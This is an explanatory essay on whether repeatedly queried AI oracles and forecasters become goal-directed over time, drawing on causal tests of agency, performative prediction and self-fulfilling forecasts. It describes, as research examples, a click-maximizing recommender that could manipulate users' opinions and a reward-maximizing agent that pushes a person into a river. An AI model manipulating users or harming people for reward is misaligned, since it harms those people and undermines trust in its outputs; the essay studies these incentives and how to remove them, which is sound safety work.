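# Time Scale and the Appearance of Goal-Directedness in Repeatedly Queried Oracles

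## One answer, many rounds: the question and the terms

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. An oracle that answers with forecasts is a predictor. Writers on AI risk have proposed oracles as a safer design than systems that act in the world, arguing that an answer changes nothing until a person acts on it. People do act on the answers and return with new questions, and developers often update the system with data that reflects the effects of those actions. Over many such rounds, an oracle can appear to pursue a goal. Researchers disagree about whether it is then an agent, and about whether to judge this by a single answer or by its behavior over many rounds.

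Suppose a city runs a forecasting program for a bridge. A driver asks how long the crossing will take at eight the next morning, and the program returns 40 minutes. Given the same question and the same traffic counts, it would return 40 minutes again, whether or not the driver took the tunnel after seeing the first forecast.

Now suppose that thousands of drivers use the program for a year, and that at the start of each month an engineer refits it to the previous month's crossing times. Each extra minute in the forecast sends enough drivers to the tunnel to shorten the crossing by half a minute. The January version, fitted to data from before the program's release, forecasts 40 minutes, so drivers avoid the bridge and the crossing takes 25. The February version therefore forecasts 25, drivers come back, and the crossing takes 32.5. March's forecast is about four minutes too high, and April's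 is about two minutes too low. By June the forecast and the crossing time are both within half a minute of 30. Roadworks in July throw the numbers off, but by December they are back near 30. Nobody wrote the number 30 into the program, but someone who had only the year's log might well conclude that it was holding the crossing time at 30 minutes, much as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees.

### Why an oracle seemed safer

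Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts possible AI systems into four "castes". An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Tools, the fourth caste, are systems that do not behave like agents, and some oracles are tools. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom counted pocket calculators as narrow oracles that already outperform people. The practical argument for preferring an oracle to a genie is that anyone who plans to confine a genie tightly could ask it for blueprints instead and leave the building to people. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a paper on methods for controlling oracles, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

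In an old objection quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI capable of superintelligent answers needs goals merely to decide how to think, since it has to plan what to find out and pick one reply from an enormous number of possible ones. Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be either a tool without aims or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. The puzzle about time arises even if Yudkowsky is wrong, because the bridge program could be a single fitted curve with no inner planning and still appear to behave the same way over the year.

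A defender of oracles can reply that the two kinds of system arrive at their answers differently. An agent's output depends on what people will do in response, while an oracle built to specification picks its answer by a criterion, such as truth, that takes no account of the response. This difference is real for a question about the melting point of tin. It is much less clear for a question about the people who will read the answer, because whether "40 minutes" is true depends on what drivers do when they see it. Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for cases where a deployed forecast influences the outcomes it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter events.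 The city's January forecast of 40 minutes could have been right if the city had kept it private.

### The loop and its four time scales

The loop starts with an answer. A person acts on the answer and changes some part of the world, which yields new data. Developers or an automatic process use the data to update the model, which then produces the next answer.

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to a textbook on feedback, explains that control engineers call a system closed loop when its parts connect in a cycle and open loop when something breaks that cycle. Breaking one link does not always open the loop. If the engineer stops refitting the bridge program but the program still takes yesterday's crossing time as an input, the drivers' reactions still affect its next answer.

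What can change depends on how much of this loop an observer considers. The *answer scale* covers one question and one answer. The world may change afterwards, but the system stays fixed within this span. At this scale, it is a passive mapping, a function from question to answer that is not altered by the effects of its answers.

At the *session scale*, users put many questions to one unchanged model and react to its answers as they go. The model is frozen, so its parameters, the numbers set during training, no longer change. The users, their surroundings and their questions can all change, and so can any record of earlier exchanges that the model receives with a new question. Its answers may therefore differ from day to day while the function stays the same. Whether that counts as adaptation is partly a matter of convention, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is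 Frame-Dependent*. If any difference in output counts, a fixed rule adapts whenever its inputs vary. A stricter standard requires a different output for the same input, which a fixed rule never produces, and a passive mapping is passive in this stricter sense.

At the *retraining scale*, the parameters themselves change as developers update a model with data collected after people used its earlier answers. The training objective and fitting procedure stay the same. The bridge program gets a new curve each month, but developers always fit it to the previous month's crossing times.

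Even that instruction can change at the *selection scale*, where people or an algorithm choose which models, settings or versions to keep. A city might drop the monthly refit, buy a different model or stop publishing forecasts on Fridays. The standard behind the choice, which could be forecast error, revenue or the number of complaints, stays fixed at least for a while. That standard need not appear anywhere in any version of the program.

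These names refer to what can change, and elapsed time is a poor guide to which one applies. A video platform might retrain its recommender every hour, while one person's session with a chat assistant whose weights are fixed might last for weeks.

### Feedback and goal-directedness

In its broad sense, feedback means that two or more systems influence each other, as the drivers and the forecasts do. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding text of cybernetics, used the word more narrowly. In their usage, an object's distance from a goal controls its behavior, and signals from the goal hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot. They also described how this can fail, as when a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, turns back too hard, overshoots by more, and finally misses. The monthly errors at the bridge could similarly grow instead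 of shrinking if each extra minute in the forecast took more than a minute off the crossing. Whether the bridge program has feedback in the narrow sense depends on which error is being corrected. The refit reduces the gap between the forecast and the crossing time, but nothing in the arrangement measures the gap between the crossing time and 30.

Goal-directedness is harder to define. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock does not, because its movement has no end state to reach, even though its makers had a purpose. Later philosophers looked for firmer criteria. Ernest Nagel defended two, plasticity and persistence, which Okasha (2022) sets out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal from many starting points and by different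 routes, and persistent if it makes internal adjustments to stay on course when disturbed. The textbook example is the regulation that keeps the water content of human blood at about 90 percent. Larry Wright's 1976 formula, which Trusted (1987) reproduces in *Teleological Explanations*, adds a causal requirement: a system does B for the sake of G if and only if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

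The bridge arrangement's outward behavior over the year fits Nagel's marks well. It would approach 30 minutes from other starting forecasts, and it returned to 30 minutes after the roadworks. But it fails Wright's condition, because each forecast occurred because it fitted last month's data, not because it tended to bring the crossing to 30 minutes. This causal condition is the one to keep for oracles, since the worry is that their answers might come to be selected for their effects.

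Some researchers doubt that goal-directedness is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a formal model fits a system. Goals can also be described at different levels of detail, so a mouse heading for cheese might be after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They propose using simulations to study how behavior unfolds over time and in context. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also emphasizes organization over time. By contrast, Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, rejects the idea that goals exist only relative to human interest, because forms of life that nobody ever discovers would then have no goals, and taking an interest in a marble would give it one.

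However that dispute is resolved, much depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary, which is one of the commitments that Abel and colleagues say any verdict about agency requires. If the system is only the fitted curve, the environment changes it with each monthly refit, but if the system also includes the refitting procedure, the refit is its own adaptation. Observers often redraw the boundary in this way when they move from the session scale to the retraining scale, so an apparent disagreement about time can be a disagreement about boundaries.

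### Changing, settling and pursuing

A log of a system's behavior can show movement for different reasons. The weakest kind of movement is plain change, in which later states differ from earlier ones. For example, if a new housing estate doubles the traffic, the engineer's next refit will raise the forecasts. This change needs no endpoint or purpose.

A system *settles* when its changes die down at some state and it returns there after moderate disturbances. Bedau's examples are a marble in a bowl and a damped pendulum, which both show plasticity and persistence although hardly anyone would call them goal-directed. Nagel and others tried to exclude such cases by adding conditions, and Bedau answered with more elaborate pendulums. If the condition is that at least two independent forces must restore the system, a pendulum with a steel bob can meet it with a magnet placed underneath. Gravity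 and magnetism then both pull the bob back to rest, but the magnet has not given the pendulum a goal. Bedau concluded that no definition of goal-directedness can succeed if it leaves out value. For oracles, a more modest conclusion is enough, which is that extra users, data and rounds of retraining can make settling more intricate without turning it into something else.

*The ground of optimization*, by contrast, counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. It compares this with the same valley plus a robot that has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball on its own stops, but a capable robot lifts it over. A tiny change to the robot's memory could also give the robot a different target, while no comparably small change would do that for the ball. In this view, the two cases lie on a continuum. Even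 someone who rejects the continuum can use the barrier to test whether a system still reaches the same end state when its usual path is blocked.

A toll on the tunnel would be a barrier in the bridge example. Suppose it adds 12 minutes to the bridge crossing at any given forecast, because fewer drivers are willing to switch. After some months of refitting, the forecast and the crossing time settle at 38 minutes. The forecast is right, and nothing pushes the crossing time back toward 30. A program that pursued a 30-minute crossing would instead announce 54 minutes, the forecast now needed to send enough drivers into the tunnel, and it would be wrong by 24 minutes every day.

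A system *pursues* something, then, when its changes are chosen for their effects, whether or not anyone intends this. Suppose the city tries several versions of the program for a month each and keeps the one with the smallest error. One version breaks its forecast down by quarter-hour. Drivers use the extra detail to spread out their departures, which makes traffic steadier and easier to forecast. That version wins partly because of how its answers changed the traffic. In the monthly refit, by contrast, the engineer compares every candidate curve with the same crossing times, which earlier forecasts helped to produce, so a candidate's own effect on drivers plays no part in the comparison.

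### Three questions for any case

The same three questions apply to a thought experiment, a formal model or a deployed product:

1. What adapts? It may be the model's parameters, the set of versions in use, or only the people around a frozen model.
2. To what does it adapt? Past outcomes, users' ratings and the preferences of whoever picks the next version can pull in different directions.
3. Would it adapt differently if the consequences of its answers changed?

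The question about consequences is a loose form of the adaptation test, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes from Kenton and colleagues. The test counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy were its actions to affect the world differently. For the monthly refit, the answer is yes in one sense, because if the drivers had ignored the forecasts, crossing times would have been different and the refit would have arrived at another number. But given the same month of data, the engineer would get the same curve however the next month's drivers were going to react to it. In the contest between versions, a change in consequences changes the winner. If quarter-hour forecasts made drivers bunch together, errors would rise and the city would drop that version. A yes therefore means little until someone has traced how the effects of an answer alter later answers.

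## A thermostat, a bandit and a recommender: a causal test of agency at different time scales

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment for tracing such effects. It also proposes the adaptation test, under which an agent is a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent. It stops the water as well as a rock picked for the job would, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

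Kenton and colleagues use the rock to answer a rival definition by Orseau and colleagues, which treats a system as an agent when an objective gives a compressed description of its behavior. They object that this definition considers only what a system actually does, so someone using it may mistake a lucky fit for a choice. The bridge program's log could lead to the same mistake. "Keep the crossing at 30 minutes" is a short and accurate description of most of the year, and only a change in the surroundings, such as the tunnel toll, shows that it is wrong.

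### Variables for what happens and for how it happens

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3.

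The *object-level variables* record what happens in one round: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is the slipperiness of the ice for the mouse's position, the odds of finding cheese on each side for the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for its choice. Arrows can also run between mechanisms. If an experimenter reverses the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, going left now succeeds with probability 0.7, and a mouse that knows this goes left. An arrow therefore runs from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule.

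The mouse must be able to learn that the cheese's placement has changed. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, is an object-level intervention. The mouse does not get the cheese, and its rule stays the same. A mechanism intervention changes how the cheese is placed in every round, so a mouse that remembers earlier rounds can learn of the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore measure the mouse's rule after many rounds, once its learning has converged. Their definition does not mention time, but the experiment behind it requires a lasting change and enough time to observe the system's response.

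An arrow between mechanisms does not by itself show what the mouse values. The mouse would also change its rule if the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way, since it would then have to aim left to land on the right. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the experimenter can hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. Its response to the cheese odds does not depend on any later effect, because nothing in the model comes after the cheese.

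Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule a *terminal edge*. In general, an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it remains when W no longer affects anything downstream, but vanishes when V no longer affects anything downstream. The second condition excludes variables that change with their surroundings for reasons unrelated to their downstream effects. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility (something that a decision optimizes) if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. If one event causes a second, which causes a third, and no arrows connect their mechanisms, the procedure finds no agent.

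### The thermostat and the trained policy

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is too cold, making the room colder. The thermostat can correct for an open window, which changes the temperature, but not for a change in what its switching does. Under the adaptation test, it is therefore not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the altered heater.

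Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same way. The learned policy usually stops changing after training. A policy that learned to go right for cheese, and that cannot see where the cheese is, will keep going right after the cheese has moved. If developers train it again with the cheese in the new place, it will learn to go left. The training process therefore counts as an agent, while the learned policy in general does not. They take this to mean that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, although other writers dispute that a system's creation should count toward its agency.

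The bridge program fits this pattern. The curve alone does not respond to changes in how drivers react, but the curve together with the monthly refit does. The idea of a terminal edge helps establish what this combined system adapts toward. If the city began to score the forecasts against tunnel times, the engineer would refit the curve to those times, and changes on the bridge would stop mattering. So the utility is forecast accuracy, and no part of the system has a 30-minute crossing as a goal.

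Even this overstates what the refit does. The proof that the procedure correctly identifies agents assumes that every agent chooses the best policy available to it after each change, which would include using its own influence. The engineer's refit does not use the program's influence on drivers.

### Two rounds of a bandit

Mechanism variables are easy to identify when the example is a mouse on a drawn grid. In *Discovering agents*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that applying the test to a physical system requires knowing what counts as its policy, and doubted that this has a right answer. One of the paper's authors replied that Appendix B derives which variables are mechanisms from only the object-level variables of a repeated game.

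The game in Appendix B is a bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round an algorithm chooses an arm and receives a payout. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Draw two rounds. In each round the choice of arm affects the payout, so X¹ → U¹ and X² → U².
2. Add the mechanisms. The mechanism of a choice is the rule for picking an arm, and the mechanism of a payout is the odds on the arms. Because the algorithm learns, the second round's rule depends on the first round's arm and payout.
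3. Marginalize the first round, which means removing X¹ and U¹ from the graph while keeping any dependence that ran through them. The first round's odds used to affect the second round's rule by way of the first payout. This path now becomes a direct arrow.
4. Merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, so that one node stands for the rule and one for the odds. To observe the merged rule is to observe the rule in round two. To intervene on a merged node is to set it in both rounds.

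This leaves a single choice, a single payout, and an arrow from the odds to the rule. The arrow is terminal because the last payout affects nothing further. The arm is therefore a decision and the payout is its utility, although the initial diagram had neither label.

An example shows how much depends on the fourth step. The left arm pays out with probability 0.7 and the right arm with probability 0.3, the same odds the mouse faced. The algorithm picks its first arm by a coin toss, then stays with the same arm after a win and switches after a loss. It will choose left in the second round if it started left and won, or if it started right and lost, so the probability of choosing left is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7.

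If we swap the arms in the second round only, the probability of choosing left is still 0.7, because the first round went as before and the algorithm has no evidence of the swap. The only difference is that the left arm now pays worse. If we swap the arms in both rounds, the probability of choosing left becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the preference reverses. A learner that kept long-run averages and still tried both arms occasionally would choose the right arm almost every time.

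The second condition for a terminal edge also holds, because the payouts stop influencing the choice when the choice no longer affects them. This can be tested by giving both arms the same odds and varying those odds. With odds of 0.7 on both arms, the algorithm chooses left with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, and any other common odds also give 0.5.

The algorithm's choice ignores the swap within a single round but tracks it over several, so observers at these two time scales would describe it differently and both be right. In a critique in the same discussion, Roman Leventov considers it dangerous to assume that mechanisms stay fixed within a round, because people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event. The assumption suits slow learners such as the bandit algorithm and the bridge program much better than it suits reflective agents.

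### What the model leaves out

The verdict also depends on which variables the modeler includes. In Appendix C, a designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. A modeler who includes all three variables finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop followed other conventions or if people measured temperature on another scale, so the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the reading is the utility.

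If a modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer counts as the decision, because it would have been different on another scale. If the modeler keeps the blueprint but leaves out the readings, the thermometer counts as the utility, because it is now the last thing the designer's choice affects. Kenton and colleagues find none of these descriptions unreasonable. Abel and colleagues cite the causal account as support for their own view, because its conclusion about where an action originates depends entirely on the choice of variables.

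This matters for oracles because a model that omits the source of an adaptation attributes it to whatever variables remain. If an analyst leaves the engineer and the refits out of a model of the bridge, the forecast still changes when drivers' reactions change, but nothing else in the model explains why. The forecast then looks like a decision in its own right, as the thermometer did without its blueprint.

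An incomplete model can also hide an influence. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common reinforcement learning design that combines a critic and an actor. The critic forecasts the reward for each possible action and is trained only to be accurate. The actor picks the action with the best forecast, and that action changes the state of the world and thus the reward. This setup resembles an oracle whose user always acts on its forecasts.

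Christiano had questioned causal analyses of incentives because of this design. If a diagram shows the critic as the only agent, nothing seems to be trying to influence the world, because the critic gains nothing by changing the state or the reward. But the whole system steers toward rewarding states. The full procedure finds two agents, the critic with accuracy as its utility and the actor with the critic's forecast as its utility. A coarser model that treats both as one unit finds a single agent with an incentive to influence the world. A predictor can therefore lack any incentive to influence outcomes, as its builders intended, and still be part of a system that has such an incentive.

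### A recommender scored by a model of its users

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) had proposed a way to keep a recommender from manipulating its users. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with separate kinds of nodes for decisions, utilities and everything else. A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. A recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks has such a path, since posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. It might therefore get more clicks by provoking strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably.

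They suggested rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. The recommender would still score well by offering posts that the user likes, but changing the user's opinions would no longer raise its score, so the path through opinions disappears from the diagram.

Kenton and colleagues redrew the diagram with mechanisms and found that the answer depends on how the platform obtains the user model. Suppose that new users click on 50 percent of calm posts and 40 percent of angry ones, and that a few weeks of seeing angry posts raises their click rate on angry posts to 70 percent. If the platform fits its user model to past clicks, and most of those clicks come from people who have already seen weeks of angry posts, the model will predict a click rate of about 70 percent for angry posts, and a recommender trained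 to score well on this model will show angry posts.

Now suppose that the posts influence people differently, so that angry posts wear users out and the click rate on angry posts falls to 20 percent. After the next refit, the model predicts 20 percent and the recommender switches to calm posts. Its policy has adapted to a change in how its posts affect users. In the mechanised graph, a path runs from the mechanism of the users' influenced opinions, through the scoring rule, to the recommender's policy.

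This path is absent if the platform obtains predictions that leave out the influence of earlier posts. For example, it could show each post on its own to people who have not used the service before. Whether angry posts later excite people or tire them, the platform would then measure 50 and 40 percent, and the recommender would prefer calm posts.

Kenton and colleagues thought that Everitt and colleagues probably meant this second arrangement, and the wording of the original proposal supports that reading. Everitt and colleagues specified that the prediction should be about whether the *original* user, unaffected by posts read earlier, would click, and they suggested training a model on how many clicks each post would get if offered individually. Their text stated this condition, but their diagram did not show it. According to Kenton and colleagues, such diagrams are reliable only if no arrows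 run into the mechanisms of variables other than decisions. The scoring rule violates this requirement as soon as the platform refits it on clicks that the recommender helped to produce.

The two arrangements can look identical between refits, because the scoring rule is fixed and the recommender's effect on a user's opinions doesn't change its score for a given post. At the retraining scale, one month's posts affect the clicks that set the next month's scores. Kenton and colleagues say that the resulting path can be interpreted as goal-directed influence on the user. That seems too strong for the example above. The policy responds to the effects of influence, but the platform never compares posts by what they will do to opinions later. As with the bridge, the loop may only be settling. To show that it is pursuing changed opinions, one would need evidence that some posts or policies are selected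 *because* they change opinions.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe the intended arrangement in more detail. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to write down what we want from it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their method scores an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. They interpret the earlier proposal as a special case in which the platform learns a model of someone's preferences and then freezes it.

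In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river to get past. An agent that maximizes reward pushes the person. A second agent, scored as if the person always stayed on the path, takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, this second agent takes the short way, so it responds to the change even though it had no reason to cause it.

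A system can still influence something after its incentive to do so is removed. In a simulation of content recommendation by Farquhar and colleagues, users' preferences still drifted, though more slowly, under an objective that removed the incentive to change them.

### A frozen model that reads about the change

So far, a frozen system has failed the adaptation test and a system that developers keep updating has passed it. Language models do not fit this division, because their parameters can stay fixed while they receive a long text, the context, which may describe what their answers now cause.

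A frozen language model that replaced the bridge program and knew only the traffic counts from before the release would forecast 40 minutes. An operator could then add a note to its context saying that drivers will see the forecast and that the crossing will take 45 minutes minus half the number the model announces. A capable model asked for an accurate forecast can solve the equation and answer 30, which the refitted curve took months to approach. If the note also mentions the toll, which raises the 45 to 57, the answer becomes 38, so the model's forecast changes with its consequences without any change to the parameters.

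Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed, and they mention that natural language makes informing them easy. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* includes this condition in its version of the definition, which covers systems that would adapt "if they were aware" of the difference. It is not obvious why telling a model about a change in a prompt should count any less than announcing the change to a person.

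One could object that the model follows the same function throughout and only receives a different input. The objection holds under the stricter standard of adaptation, which requires a different output for the same input, but it applies equally to the bandit algorithm, which always stays after a win and switches after a loss. Appendix B classifies the bandit's choice as a decision because it treats the first round as shaping the rule for the second. If the first round had stayed in the graph as an ordinary input to the second choice, the rule would have been constant and no arrow would have run into it. A transcript in a language model's context can likewise count as an input or as part of what determines the current policy. Treating it as an input is natural at the answer scale. At the session scale, where the transcript grows out of the model's own earlier answers and people's reactions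 to them, treating it as part of what determines the policy is at least as good.

A system with frozen weights can therefore still adapt by using new information in its context. How well language models do this depends on whether someone describes a change to them or they have to infer it from results.

Some researchers test for intentions in much the same way. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends an outcome if it would find another action just as good once that other action was guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies this test to language models by changing the prompt, which requires no retraining. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells the user to call an ambulance. If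 GPT-4 gives different advice once the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, by this definition it intended to get the user to call one.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through small mazes one step at a time, with the full map written out as text. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in only 17 percent of runs. The model's behavior mostly changed with the key's usefulness, without any training in between.

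Nearly all of the model's moves in the maze without a door were optimal, but 75 percent of the others went toward the useless key. In another maze with two equally short routes, the model collected a pointless key in about two thirds of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without the key (71 percent of runs instead of 76 percent). A system that responded only to consequences would not be expected to favor the key. The model seems to have combined sensitivity to what the key was for with a tendency to move toward keys. Still, this was one fairly small model in one kind of maze, and the map gave it all the information it needed.

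Models have done worse when they had to discover the change themselves. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports almost the same swap as the one described above for the bandit. One arm paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds reversed after 50 trials. The model tested was Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, including a similar task with several reversals. Its choices shifted away from the first arm only weakly and with great variation, and in some runs not at all. Because Centaur was trained to reproduce human choices and not to collect payouts, this result may reflect poor imitation more than an inability to adapt.

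However, other bandit tests suggest the same conclusion. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) uses the term in-context reinforcement learning to mean the ability to perform well on unfamiliar tasks without further training. The main weaknesses it reports from 2025 tests include too little exploration, caused by greediness and a bias toward frequent actions, and a failure to act on knowledge the model already has. Greediness is especially harmful after a swap. A greedy learner that remembers averages of 0.7 for the left arm and 0.3 for the right will keep pulling left while its estimate for the left arm falls toward 0.3. It may not try the right arm for a very long time, and so may not discover that the right arm now yields 0.7.

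A poor result can also come from a lack of ability, which has to be separated from a lack of direction. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities toward a given goal, and they measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

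The models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, a model's measuring skill would let it reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. Measuring skill doesn't itself raise or lower this score, because the 17 cm already accounts for it.

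The researchers queried the models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Many took fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, close enough to 1 that the researchers could not be certain they fell short. Both models are now old, so their scores do not establish a limit on what frozen models can do.

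Given such results, a measure of degree is more informative than a plain yes or no. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose using mechanism interventions at different time scales to measure how quickly and effectively a system adapts. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They also use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They think language models likely belong to the last and highest kind, because these models can learn some things from a prompt and learn much from humans during their initial training. In the online discussion of the adaptation test, one of the paper's authors tentatively called systems "proper agents" if they are agentic in themselves instead of inheriting their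 agency from evolution, design or training. The author gave the example of humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

A frozen language model that reads the operator's note can arguably be called an agent, but its adaptation lasts only while the note is in its context. If the operator clears the context at midnight and forgets to add the note again, the model's forecast the next morning is 40 minutes.

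## A forecaster asked again and again: the Predict-O-Matic

On the bridge, only one forecast could come true once drivers had seen it, and the monthly refits reached it. A forecast that comes true after people have heard it and acted on it is a *fixed point*. Some situations may not have one. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, replied by proving that some public forecast comes true if outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps.

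The proof for a single probability is short. A forecaster announces that an event has probability p, and R(p) is the event's actual probability once people have reacted. Because R(p) lies between 0 and 1, R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R is continuous, R(p) − p must therefore equal zero for some p, and any such p is a correct forecast. For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead.

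The proof does not establish how many correct forecasts there are. Simon pointed out, in a passage quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, that an election may have several. One of them always leaves the winner unchanged, but a pollster who publishes a different one may be exactly right about the result and also have caused the other candidate to lose.

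### Asking about a bank run

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. With simpler numbers than the paper's, let the chance of a run be 0.1 for any forecast p up to 0.3. It then rises linearly, as R(p) = 2p − 0.5, to 0.9 at a forecast of 0.7, and stays there for higher forecasts. Three forecasts are then correct: 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

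Now an editor asks the AI the same question every morning. The model is frozen, but its input includes the last published forecast. It correctly works out how depositors are responding to that number, but ignores that today's number will replace it. Each answer is therefore R of the previous one. If the first published forecast was 0.45, the next answers are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and then they stay at 0.10. If the first was 0.55, the next are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. Both series end in a forecast that is exactly right, but the bank is calm in the first case and a run is probable in the second.

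The same function produced both series, which differ only because they started from different numbers. Someone who saw only the second might suspect the AI of wanting the run. The middle fixed point, 0.5, is also a correct forecast, but the editor will almost never see it. Each round doubles the forecast's distance from 0.5, so a first forecast of 0.501 reaches 0.9 within nine rounds.

Adding a barrier, like the earlier tunnel toll, leads to the same conclusion. A partial deposit guarantee might calm people, so that the chance of a run starts to rise only at a forecast of 0.4 and reaches 0.9 only at 0.8. In that case, a forecast that starts at 0.55 falls to 0.40 and then to 0.10, so the AI does not raise its forecast to get past the guarantee.

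John Maxwell, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, described this repeated use in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. Operators keep asking the same question, get a different answer each time and try to find out what is wrong, until the answers settle at a fixed point that nobody was looking for. Maxwell noted that two predictors with no knowledge of themselves could also reach such a fixed point together if each received the other's latest forecasts.

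Asking repeatedly leads to a fixed point from nearby starting points if R has a slope between −1 and 1 there, as at 0.1 and 0.9 in the bank example. Forecasts that provoke a strong counter-reaction can fail this condition, and the answers may then never settle. In 2014 a widely noticed projection put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened further, and it later got some of the credit for the international response that kept the number far lower. Suppose that the chance of a large outbreak is 0.9 for forecasts up to 0.4, falls in a straight line to 0.1 at a forecast of 0.6, and stays there. The only correct forecast is 0.5, but starting from 0.45, the answers are 0.70, then 0.10 and 0.90 alternating forever.

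If people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no fixed point. Suppose a relief fund pays out only when the forecast is at least 0.5, so that the chance of an outbreak is 0.9 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. No forecast is then correct. But if a forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 0.49 and 0.50, the average forecast is 0.495 and outbreaks happen half the time. Anyone comparing long-run averages would see almost nothing wrong, although each forecast is off by about 0.4.

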